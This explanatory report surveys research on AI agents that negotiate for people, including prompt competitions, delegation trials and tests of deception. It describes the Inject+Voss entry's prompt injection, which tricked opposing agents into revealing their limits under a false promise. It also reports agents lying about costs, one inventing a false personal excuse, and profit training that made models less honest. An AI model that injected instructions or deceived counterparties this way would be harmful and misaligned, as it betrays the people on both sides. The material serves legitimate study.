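Each entrant wrote a single prompt that had to work in any role. Before each prompt, the organisers added a sentence telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on the entrant's advice. In pilot tests, this sentence made agents follow their instructions more closely, although a model can't forget its training.

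In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. The final had 197 agents and three exercises, and in each exercise every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. The preliminary round had 64,262 negotiations and the final had 115,836, for a total of 180,098. An early draft gives a total of about 120,000, which is close to the figure for the final alone. The top rankings stabilized after about 200 negotiations per agent, and each agent had 392 per exercise, so luck probably had little effect on who ranked highest.

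The first of the final's three exercises was about the price of a used chair. A shop sold similar chairs for $120 and would buy this one for $40, so the two sides had $80 to divide, as in the hotel example. In another exercise, a landlord and tenant negotiated a rental contract, and in the third, a recruiter and candidate negotiated a job. These two exercises each involved several issues, which left room for integrative bargaining. Each side could earn up to 3,500 points in them, and got 500 if the talks failed.

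The organisers measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied the other side was, and how many messages the talks took. To measure satisfaction, they had the opposing agent answer a questionnaire designed for human negotiators.

To compare styles, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, sympathy and understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant firmness and pressing one's own interests, for instance by opening with an ambitious price or using an outside option as leverage. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts, and those scores agreed well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

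Warm prompts were not always honest. Mr. Nice Guy scored 95 for warmth, and its prompt told the agent to thank the other side for its help. The prompt also suggested asking for the table for free in exchange for a promise to find ten more buyers by the next day, which the agent had no way to do.

### More deals, or more from each deal

Warm agents reached agreement more often in all four exercises. The regression results imply that an agent with a warmth score of 80 would agree on a price for the chair about 74% of the time, compared with 61% for an agent scoring 20. The coefficients are heavily rounded, so the true gap could be from about 6 to 19 percentage points.

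An agent that accepts worse prices can still earn more on average if it closes more deals. Suppose, using invented figures, that a soft agent and a firm agent each bargain for the traveller over the $80 surplus. The soft agent gains $38 from each deal and closes 75% of its negotiations, so it averages 0.75 × $38 = $28.50. The firm agent gains $44 from each deal but closes only 60%, so it averages 0.60 × $44 = $26.40. The firm agent would have to close about 65% to match the soft agent's average.

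The competition's results follow this pattern for warmth. The table shows how an agent's own gain changes when either score rises by 50 points. "All talks" includes negotiations that failed.

| Exercise (average gain) | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table ($37) | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Chair ($28) | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
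| Job (1,634 points) | +112 | −33 | no clear effect | +28 |
| Tenancy (1,900 points) | +226 | −90 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warmth raised earnings in every exercise, although warm agents usually took less from each deal they closed. An early draft reported higher earnings for warm agents only in the exercises with several issues. Dominant agents took more of each deal in two of the four exercises. Their negotiations also ran about two messages longer for a 50-point rise in dominance.

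Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article from MIT's business school, that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. The regressions suggest that their coldness was the problem, because dominance had no detectable effect on the rate of agreement. Therapist 2.0, an agent that scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, was told to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get the best terms. It did well on both deals reached and earnings.

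The Art of the Deal was at the other extreme, with a warmth score of 0 and a dominance score of 100. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), opponents routinely walked away from its tactics. In one published conversation, it mocked a buyer's offers and refused to sell the chair for less than $140. The buyer left to get a similar chair from the shop for $120, which would have been the right decision even if the seller had asked for $140 politely. So some of the failures that look like reactions to rudeness may have been sensible responses to bad prices.

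Friendly language may also have helped by drawing out information. Warm agents expressed more gratitude and asked more questions. The early draft reported that dominant agents asked more questions, but the later analysis found no such effect.

An agent gained even more from its opponent's warmth than from its own. In the chair exercise, it gained $4.50 from a 50-point rise in its opponent's warmth, compared with $3 from the same rise in its own. This makes sense if warmth helps both sides reach a deal but gives the other side slightly more of the deal's value. Travellers and hotels should therefore both hope that the other side's agent is friendly.

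These effects are modest, with warmth and dominance together explaining 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from individual negotiations. They are also correlations. Entrants chose their own wording, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their prompts colder and more dominant on average for the final, so many evidently expected toughness to help.

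A proper test would change only the tone of a prompt. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose such experiments, which would vary an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps. They also cite mixed results among people. In one study, agreeable and outgoing people did worse when bargaining over a single issue but not over several. In another, negotiators who deliberately showed positive emotion closed more deals and won more concessions. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which agents traded employees' real belongings, provides separate evidence on the effect of aggressive instructions.

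The choice of model also matters. The GPT-4o-mini agents failed to agree in about a third of the final's negotiations, so warmth had plenty of room to help. Recent models closed nearly all the worthwhile deals in *TERMS-Bench*. If nearly every negotiation succeeds, warmth can prevent few failures, and it may still lead to worse terms in each deal. However, those recent models conceded too much to friendly opponents, so warmth might help by winning concessions.

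### The winner that prepared in private

The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote a long analysis before bargaining. Its instructions were to rank its objectives, work out what each item was worth, set a walk-away price, consider what the other side might want, and then plan its opening, concessions and bottom line. Getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting. NegoMate's creator also took precautions to keep opponents from seeing the analysis.

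NegoMate reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, compared with an average of about 67% in the final. The early draft ranked it in the 99th percentile for value created, the 97th for counterparts' satisfaction and the 93rd for value claimed. The later version ranked it first for points earned in the job and tenancy exercises, second for satisfaction and third for value created.

These rankings partly depend on each other. Nearly all job deals created a total of about 4,290 points, typically differing by less than 90, while a failed negotiation left the two sides with a combined 1,000 points. An agent's average for value created therefore mostly reflected how often it reached agreement.

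The same was true of satisfaction. Opponents who reached a deal on the chair rated their satisfaction at about 5.7 on a seven-point scale, with very little variation. The averages imply a rating of about 3.4 when the talks failed. So an agent that reached a deal in most of its negotiations would rank high on both measures, almost regardless of how it treated its opponents. NegoMate's points are stronger evidence of bargaining skill, because they also depend on how the two sides divided the total.

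A model's satisfaction ratings are also an imperfect guide to a person's. In a separate study, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read 228 negotiations and predict how the human participants had rated them. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' own ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. The competition also included a trial against people, but the early draft reports only 1,550 negotiations, far short of the 100 per agent the organisers thought they needed for a reliable ranking.

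One published conversation suggests how preparation could have helped. When selling the chair, NegoMate wrote in its notes that it would accept no less than $100, although it could otherwise sell to the shop for $40. It sold for $100 and kept $60 of the $80 surplus. By setting itself a higher minimum, it acted much like Schelling's less desperate representative. However, an agent that does this could turn down a $90 offer that its principal would gladly take.

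The competition doesn't show how much of NegoMate's success came from the written analysis, because its prompt differed from the others in many other ways, such as telling the agent to let the other side name the first price. GPT-4o-mini does not reason step by step unless told to, so the prompt may have prompted reasoning that many newer models do by themselves. In *PieArena*, the benchmark built on business-school exercises, Zhu and colleagues found that a GPT-5 agent matched or outperformed trained business students. A traveller with a recent model might gain more from telling it accurately what she wants than from giving it a long list of preparatory steps.

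### The entry that got opponents to reveal their limits

Another successful entry, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which tricks a language model into obeying instructions in another party's text. The agent told opponents to disclose the worst terms they would accept, falsely assuring them that it would not see the answer. It took those terms if they complied and otherwise kept objecting to their offers, a tactic from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

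In a published example, the buyer revealed that it would pay $120 for the chair. Inject+Voss accepted that price, leaving the buyer no better off than if it had gone to the shop. This is the extreme form of the budget leaks in the consumer-product experiment, and it took only one message. People would probably recognise such a request as improper, as Walsh notes, but a model trained to follow instructions may not.

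Inject+Voss ranks first for value claimed in the early draft and second in the later version. Counterparts rated it in the bottom 4% in the early draft and the bottom 12% in the later one. Ratings closely followed whether the talks reached agreement, so the low ratings may come more from talks that failed when the trick didn't work than from resentment among the agents it fooled. An agent that has given away its whole surplus may not notice, so a consumer agent's own report that a negotiation went well is weak evidence that it did.

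The early draft adds that the creator of Inject+Voss worked for a company selling AI negotiation software. Pactum's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* is apparently this entrant's account of winning the prize for value claimed. Pactum supplies Walmart's negotiating software. The entrant recommends using a language model for the conversation and ordinary code for the arithmetic and limits. A limit in code would stop the traveller's agent from paying $210, but not from revealing that she would pay $200.

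### When a cold agent might do better

In the competition, an agent that failed to agree could not try someone else, but a traveller often can. Suppose the two agents in the earlier illustration can approach a second, similar hotel if the first negotiation fails, with the same chance of success. The soft agent now gets a deal 94% of the time and averages $35.63, while the firm agent gets one only 84% of the time but averages more, at $36.96. If the traveller has time for only one negotiation, the soft agent is still the better choice.

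All three exercises in the final also had a possible deal that would leave both sides better off. That favours agents that tend to reach agreement, but an agent eager to please could do harm when no price suits both sides.

The agents also did not remember one another, so none lost a later deal because of a bad reputation. The organisers did give weight to counterparts' satisfaction. But a hotel chain that dealt with the same brand of consumer agent every day could learn to distrust it if it used tricks, or to exploit it if it was always accommodating.

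Jared Curhan, the MIT negotiation researcher who co-wrote the study, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has much more power. A side with very poor alternatives may keep talking even if the other side is cold or disrespectful. A vendor agent selling the last room in town would then have little need to be pleasant. Vaccaro and Curhan cite similar evidence from people, an experiment in which anger won concessions only from negotiators with poor alternatives.

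Language models may not respond to power the way people do. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four leading models, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted to their situation, while the models tended to aim for fixed outcomes regardless of their leverage. A consumer agent that did the same might walk away from a rude vendor agent even when its principal has no other option.

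## Trials in which people delegate to agents

The MIT entrants volunteered for a contest and could practise before submitting a prompt, whereas a traveller booking a room is more likely to give her agent a sentence or two. Since 1996, researchers have run a few trials in which people who were not negotiation specialists had software negotiate a trade for them. In the trial closest to real shopping, people with a weaker agent got worse prices and gave no clear sign of noticing. The trials gave conflicting results on how much a person's instructions matter.

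### Three strategies on a menu

*Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, described a prototype website where people created agents to buy and sell for them, as a new kind of classified ad. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reports a trial of a simpler version, which Chavez and Maes's laboratory, the MIT Media Lab, ran in October 1996 with 171 visitors to a one-day symposium. The visitors came from industry, many had little technical background, and none had come across Kasbah before. The designers kept the new agents simple because earlier tests suggested that people were uneasy about delegating a purchase to an agent with complex, unpredictable behaviour.

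Each visitor received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. The objects included mugs, watches and boxes of chocolates. At the end of the day, visitors could buy a bottle of wine for 70 bits. At a kiosk, visitors told an agent what to buy or sell, which price to start from, the worst price to accept and which of three strategies to follow. Any agent that had not yet made a deal reached its worst price at five o'clock.

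The three strategies set how quickly an agent conceded over time. An "anxious" agent conceded at a steady rate, a "cool-headed" one conceded more slowly at first, and a "frugal" one started more slowly still. In the formula used in the tournaments, they correspond roughly to β values of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If a buyer's bids could range from $100 to $200, halfway through the day the anxious agent would be bidding $150, the cool-headed one $125 and the frugal one about $113.

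Visitors seemed to have little trouble understanding the agents' strategies. Some created three agents to sell the same object, each with a different strategy, to check that they behaved as described. Visitors gave most agents the anxious strategy, even though the menu listed it last and had no default. A few informal interviews suggested that they chose it because they were eager to trade.

Eagerness seems to raise the price a buyer pays. Anxious agents paid about 45 bits on average for a mug, while frugal ones paid about 25. The anxious agents succeeded more often, with 90% getting a mug compared with 65% of the frugal ones. On those figures, the anxious strategy was better only for visitors who valued the mug at more than 97 bits. At that value, both strategies have an expected gain of about 47 bits, since 0.90 × (97 − 45) and 0.65 × (97 − 25) are equal. Probably few visitors valued a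 mug that highly.

The comparison is rough because visitors chose their own strategies, and someone who badly wanted a mug may have both picked "anxious" and set a high limit. For most of the other goods, frugal buyers completed the highest percentage of deals. Chavez and colleagues suggest this was because visitors kept intervening. Each visitor changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average, so they were partly bargaining by hand.

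Some visitors also bought more than they could pay for. Each agent kept to its own limit, but nothing tracked their combined spending. A visitor with 50 bits could send one agent to buy a mug for up to 45 and another to buy a watch for up to 40, and both might succeed. When the organisers asked why, they found that a few people had misunderstood how their agents bargained, others had failed to sell things in time, and some had assumed they could have credit or that play money didn't matter. The designers had considered linking agents so that one purchase would cancel the rest, but they thought it would take too long to teach. A traveller whose agent makes binding offers to five hotels at once would need that feature.

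Of the 625 agents, 510 found a deal. That figure is weak evidence of how a real market would perform, because the organisers supplied the missing goods or money when only one party turned up, and near the close they sent in their own agents to distribute what was left. They concluded that people's trust in agents would limit the use of agents more than the technology would, and that users had to be able to understand and control an agent easily. A longer-running marketplace for the whole university followed, which Smith (1998) describes in the thesis *Kasbah@MIT*. The marketplace's designers planned to let users report people who backed out of deals their agents had made.

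### One car, many authors

Kasbah users could choose among three curves, but people can give a language-model agent any instruction, so its results may depend on how well they write. Imas, Lee and Misra isolated this skill in *Agentic Interactions* (December 2025) by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide.

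After seeing examples of good and bad "playbooks", each participant wrote one for a buyer agent and one for a seller agent. They could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting. Their bonus was a thousandth of the average surplus their two agents won, so someone whose agents averaged half of the $4,000 surplus earned $2. Other participants bargained over the same car themselves, each as either buyer or seller.

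*Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports several of the study's main figures. The article is by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers and uses the study's results to promote them. It reports that 299 people wrote instructions and 304 bargained directly. All the agents ran on the same model, and buyers' agents met sellers' agents in a round-robin tournament.

The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained directly, although giving timid and confident hagglers the same competent model might have been expected to make results more alike. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher with agents, which corresponds to a standard deviation only about 8% higher.

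The pattern of deals changed more than their overall spread. About 35% of the deals between people split the $4,000 surplus evenly, at a price of $20,000, compared with about 14% of those between agents. In some negotiations between agents, the seller got almost none of the surplus. A person who bargains badly can still suggest an even split, and another person may feel obliged to accept, but an agent instructed to maximise surplus may have no reason to.

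The researchers measured how much it mattered who wrote the agents' instructions by comparing how each person's agents did across many opponents. eLLMo attributes about 73% of the variation in how the surplus was divided to who wrote the two sets of instructions. The rest includes the randomness of the model, which bargains differently each time even with an identical prompt.

The wording of the prompts, summarized numerically, explained 63% of the variation in how well the agents did, while personal characteristics of the people who wrote them, including demographics and personality, explained about 17%. The agents never received the personal information, so those characteristics could affect the result only through what people wrote.

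Women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained directly, but agents instructed by women unexpectedly did better than those instructed by men. This suggests that delegation can remove a disadvantage people face when they bargain directly, and presumably can also create new ones. However, all the personal characteristics together explained so little that gender can't reliably predict how a particular woman's agent will perform.

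The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own objective. The researchers found that this ability varied considerably and that people's characteristics partly predicted it. eLLMo goes further and treats everything those characteristics did not explain as machine fluency. Some of that must be chance, and some may be bargaining knowledge that would also help the person negotiate face to face. Participants also instructed buyer agents better than seller agents, so machine fluency may not be a single skill.

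Imas and colleagues use "specification hazard" for the related danger that an agent may pursue a goal other than its principal's because its instructions were incomplete. A seller who asks for "the best deal possible" might get an agent that tries to close quickly or avoid an argument. The participants in this study had examples, practice and a financial reason to be precise, and ordinary users would often have none of these. But a commercial shopping agent would come with instructions written by its supplier, which could narrow the gap between good and bad writers.

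### Sixty-nine colleagues trade their belongings

The Camry experiment assigned people their preferences, but in Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded things that people actually owned. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office volunteered and received $100 each to spend. Anthropic's language model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they hoped to buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers shaped their agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

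Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

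| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, as it is for the first result and both price results. The median price in the markets was $12 and the mean about $20, so either side gained roughly an eighth of the mean price by having the better model. In the simulated purchases of cars, electronics and homes, buyers with weak agents paid only about 2% more.

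The buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally in this trial, whereas the seller's mattered far more in the simulations. Weak buyers in the simulations could start from a public list price, but a colleague's old bicycle doesn't have one. In one market, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38. In another, an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65, after the buyer's agent had advertised that it could spend up to $100.

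These price estimates come from completed sales between agents that chose whom to trade with. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate Opus agents' advantage in haggling if those agents were also better at finding good opportunities. A more direct comparison covers 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through an Opus seller and once through a Haiku seller. Opus sellers got $3.64 more on average. The raw averages exaggerate the difference between models more. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items, and the $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression estimate for changing the buyer's model.

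Giving everyone Opus would not necessarily add two deals per person, because an Opus agent that reaches a buyer first may take a sale that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals across all four markets, slightly fewer than the average.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated the deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

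This evidence is weaker than it looks. The average would also be 4 if people thought many deals were unfair but disagreed about who had lost. Only 28 people compared markets, and at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. People may also care more about which things they got than about saving a couple of dollars. Still, these participants could compare four sets of results, while a traveller who books one room through one agent sees only the price she paid. She is even less likely to discover that a better agent would have got her a lower price.

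Participants enjoyed the experiment, in which Claude traded for them, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and they were trading with colleagues they would see again, which gave them more reason to be considerate than a hotel would have when its agent bargains with a customer.

### What a short interview leaves out

One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. The agent had guessed the participant's taste correctly but didn't know about the first snowboard, which made the purchase pointless. Another agent arranged for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, and blamed a delay on being busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person writing online. The false excuse gained the agent nothing, but a vendor could reasonably object if an agent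 made up facts about the customer it represented while negotiating a rental.

People tire of questions, as Baarslag and colleagues noted, and the number an agent needs to ask can grow quickly. A hotel with five optional extras can offer 32 packages. If the value of each extra doesn't depend on the others, five questions are enough to price them all. But a traveller may want breakfast only if she gets late checkout, or parking only if the airport transfer is expensive. The agent then has to guess some of her preferences or ask about every combination, which will annoy her.

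Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents guess people's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get half the pairs right. The agent judged 27 of the 45 possible pairs correctly, instead of 22 or 23. Suppose two agents agree to swap books because each expects its own person to prefer the other book. If each agent is right 61% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both people will be happier with the swap only 37% of the time, and both will be less happy 15% of the time. Real agents may do better by trading mainly when they are confident.

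The researchers found that trading in the book markets went well, and that the markets fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their participants. A consumer agent may therefore gain less from a better bargaining strategy than from asking the person one more question about what they want. The judges in the AgoraBench study also cared most about getting the right item.

### How much do instructions matter?

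Anthropic describes the findings of Project Deal and the Camry experiment as somewhat in tension. In Project Deal, some of Anthropic's volunteers asked their agents to bargain hard, but this made no significant difference to how often they sold something, the prices they got or the prices they paid. In the Camry experiment, most of the variation in results came from who wrote the instructions.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Project Deal had Claude read the interviews and sort participants by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining, which is one feature of an instruction. The Camry experiment measured the effect of the entire text, including opening prices, the timing of concessions and when to walk away. In the MIT competition, where entrants also wrote whole prompts, warmth and dominance explained very little of what agents earned. The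 description of an agent's manner can therefore matter very little even if the prompt as a whole matters a great deal.

The interview would also have made people's instructions more alike, because Claude asked everyone similar questions and Anthropic prepared the final prompts. People who would have written a vague or self-defeating prompt did not write their own. In the Camry experiment, people's own words went into a standard template.

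Project Deal was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, but the p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of about $3.90 in either direction. The true effect could be a saving as large as $3.30, which is more than Opus saved its buyers. For sellers, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 75 cents to a gain of about $2.65, which is nearly as much as Opus gained for its sellers.

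The asking price may be one instruction that did affect sale prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, and Anthropic attributes nearly all of this to their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. Those sellers may just have owned better things, but if their things were similar to other sellers', telling the agent to ask for more raised the sale price. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, changing a number in an agent's prompt, its discount factor, could also change how the surplus was divided.

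The two studies also differ on how much the model matters. According to the slides for Imas and colleagues' study, better models made little difference. Researchers replayed each market in Anthropic's book trial dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. But they supplied the alternative instructions themselves, so the replays don't show how much the results would vary among prompts that ordinary people wrote for themselves.

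eLLMo concludes from the Camry results that the author of a prompt matters more than the model. The 73% figure can't support that, because the agents all used the same model. When the car, the limits and the model are all fixed, little except the wording and chance remains to explain the results. If half the agents had used GPT-3.5, the authors' share might have been much smaller.

Both the model and the instructions probably matter, and which matters more depends on how a product works. Customers of a shopping service that interviews them and writes the prompt would be in much the same position as Anthropic's volunteers, whose results depended on which model they got. People who write their own instructions are more like the Camry participants, and an exact price limit and a plan for concessions will probably help them more than telling the agent to be tough.

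### Approving each offer or handing over control

In both studies the agents acted alone once trading began. Many people would prefer to see an offer before it goes out, but an experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this preference can leave them worse off. The 243 people in the final sample, recruited online, traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each of a game's nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others decided whether to accept.

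Everyone played three games, each with a different assistant. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already chosen. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash, and players decided on every turn whether to use the assistant.

| Assistant available | Group's share of possible gains | Players who would choose it in future |
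|---|---|---|
| None (people in an earlier study) | 54% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

Players liked the adviser best, often because they felt they kept control, but groups using it did no better than earlier groups with no assistance. Groups did best with the delegate. The evidence for that gain is suggestive, since its p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons, and the comparison group came from an earlier study. The assistant's own software also captured only about 60% of the possible gains when it played against copies of itself. It would be surprising if groups that delegated only some of their moves really did better than that, so luck may account for part of the 62%.

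The researchers' explanation is still plausible. People tend to propose small, even-looking trades, such as one chip for one chip, while the delegate proposed larger, less even trades that left both sides better off. Players who had the adviser sent its proposals unchanged only about 71% of the time, and those with the coach kept their original offer about 70% of the time, so many of the unusual trades were never offered. In a related study, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that people's proposals followed norms of fairness, while language models made more generous offers that other models usually accepted.

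Some of the benefit seems to have gone to other players. In games with the delegate, players who never used it for a proposal each captured 22% of the group's possible gains, compared with 18% for players in the earlier study and 20% for those who did use it. The delegate's proposals gave its user slightly less per trade and the recipient more. But this result was not significant after correction either, and players chose whether to delegate. Those who said they preferred no assistant also found the games easier, so people who declined help may have been better players.

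The problem that led to the second snowboard also could not arise in the chip game, because the software had the exact value of every chip to its user. A player who overruled it therefore usually had no information to add. A traveller often has information her agent lacks, such as that her meeting could run late or that she already has a parking space, and she could supply it after a quick look at the proposed booking. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest giving people a short period to veto an agent's action. This could catch a mistaken purchase without requiring the person to rewrite every offer, provided the vendor's agent waits for the answer.

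## Tests of manipulation and deception between agents

A traveller who reviews a proposed booking can catch a wrong date or an unwanted extra, but she can't tell from it whether the hotel's agent lied about its costs or her own agent revealed how much she was willing to pay.

One agent can exploit another in four main ways. It can work out the other side's limits from its offers and replies. It can lie about the bargain, for instance by overstating what a room costs to supply. It can use sales pressure, such as fake awards or a warning that the offer is about to expire. And it can plant instructions in text the other agent will read, such as a hotel's description, which is known as prompt injection. The first three also work on people, but prompt injection works mainly on language models.

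### Knowing the other side's limit

Language models can reveal a lot through their offers. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, had copies of GPT-4 haggle over an object. A buyer that valued the object at about ten times the seller's production cost answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of negotiations, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. If a traveller's agent answered a quote of $150 with $160, the hotel's agent would know that the traveller's limit was well above $150.

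More recent models are surprisingly bad at using knowledge of the other side's limit. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap groceries. The models played the sealed-price game from bargaining theory, with messages and up to six rounds added. In some negotiations, one side knew the other's exact limit, while the other side knew only a range.

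The side that did not know the other's limit took between 58% and 70% of the surplus, with every model and in both roles, although theory predicts that the informed side should take most of it. Uninformed agents bargained harder because they did not know the limit, and they opened beyond it in about two-thirds of negotiations. For example, if a rice seller's minimum is $1.80, a buyer who knows only that it lies between $1.20 and $2.10 may well open near $1.20. Buyers who knew the seller's minimum opened a little higher and conceded more.

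This seems to contradict *TERMS-Bench*, where Claude Opus 4.7 bargained almost ideally once it knew its opponent's limit, urgency and attitude. But that opponent was a program following a formula, while the grocery agents faced copies of themselves that opened aggressively. Every grocery negotiation also had a worthwhile deal available, so opening aggressively risked little. It may still be unsafe for a traveller to reveal her $200 limit, because a hotel could use ordinary code to set a price based on it.

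### Bluffing and begging

Agents were learning to bluff years before today's chatbots. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks at Facebook on 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls that each person valued differently. They then rewarded an agent for its score in practice negotiations and had it simulate how a conversation might end before choosing each reply.

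The agent learned to feign interest in items it didn't value so that it could concede them later, though nobody had programmed it to deceive. In one negotiation, it valued only the two hats. It first asked for everything except the ball, and when the person refused, it said that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed, so the agent got its maximum of 10 points and the person got 6. LyingAgent won the first human-agent league with much the same tactic, but its designers had built it in.

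The trained agent also bargained hard, and people often preferred zero points to giving in to its repeated demands. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal with a person, but it did so only 57% of the time, so its overall average was 4.6. A simpler agent that only imitated people reached a deal 77% of the time and averaged 4.7. Hard bargaining can work well against software even if it fails against people. Against the imitation agent, the trained agent reached a deal 94% of the time and outscored it 8.3 to 4.2.

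Some agents also respond to a show of distress. When Bianchi and colleagues told one GPT-4 agent to fake desperation and beg, its payoff against an ordinary GPT-4 agent rose by 20%. In one published message, an agent pleaded that it desperately needed the object and was short of money. In theory, only the shortage of money should lower the price, since a desperate need is a reason for the seller to charge more.

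Insults were riskier. In a game about dividing $100, an insulting agent got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about $49, no better than without the insults, because some talks collapsed.

### How often current models mislead

Models now routinely mislead each other, though the rate depends on the model and on what they are negotiating. In the *PieArena* business-school exercises, Zhu and colleagues had another model check for lies without telling it which agent it was reading. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for Grok-4.

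Lying was often more common when the two sides bargained only over price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 23% in exercises with several issues and 50% in those about price alone, while o4-mini's was 6% and 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price talks depend on claims nobody can check, such as those about costs, urgency and quotes from elsewhere. Hotel bookings involve all three kinds of claim.

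Agents that lied more got slightly better results. The estimate is that an agent that always lied would take about 3 percentage points more of the surplus than one that never did, or about $2.60 of the traveller's $80. This is a correlation, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the models.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. An outright lie scores 0, a misleading but technically true statement scores 1, and keeping quiet about one's limit scores 2. A traveller would want her own agent to score about 2. Agents that knew the other side's limit averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, as both buyers and sellers. In one negotiation over a bag of groceries, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 misstated its costs twice and claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one, a large difference for that purchase.

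GPT-5.2 did the scoring. A second model ranked the experiments in almost the same order but classed more statements as outright lies, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. The misleading agents got the smaller share of the surplus in this test.

### Does pressure for profit make it worse?

Training a model to make money seems to make it less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that depended only on its own gain. When it knew the other side's limit, a trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, and a trained seller by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the traveller's $80 surplus, that would be $28 to $38. The more effective method for training sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money.

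Honesty scores fell by about 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers, although the reward did not favour lying. When both sides were trained together, they closed fewer deals and wasted up to 14% more of the surplus. In one published example, the trained agents' messages were as bland as before and only their prices were more extreme, so a filter for suspicious wording would have missed the problem.

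Two other projects found the same tendency in selling. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training models to win customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even when the models were told to stay truthful. One untrained model's pitch for a case did not mention the material, but a trained version made up the claim that the case was silicone. *EvoEmo* (2025) used a process modelled on evolution to select sellers that got high prices. This favoured psychological pressure and mild deception because they were easy ways to raise the price.

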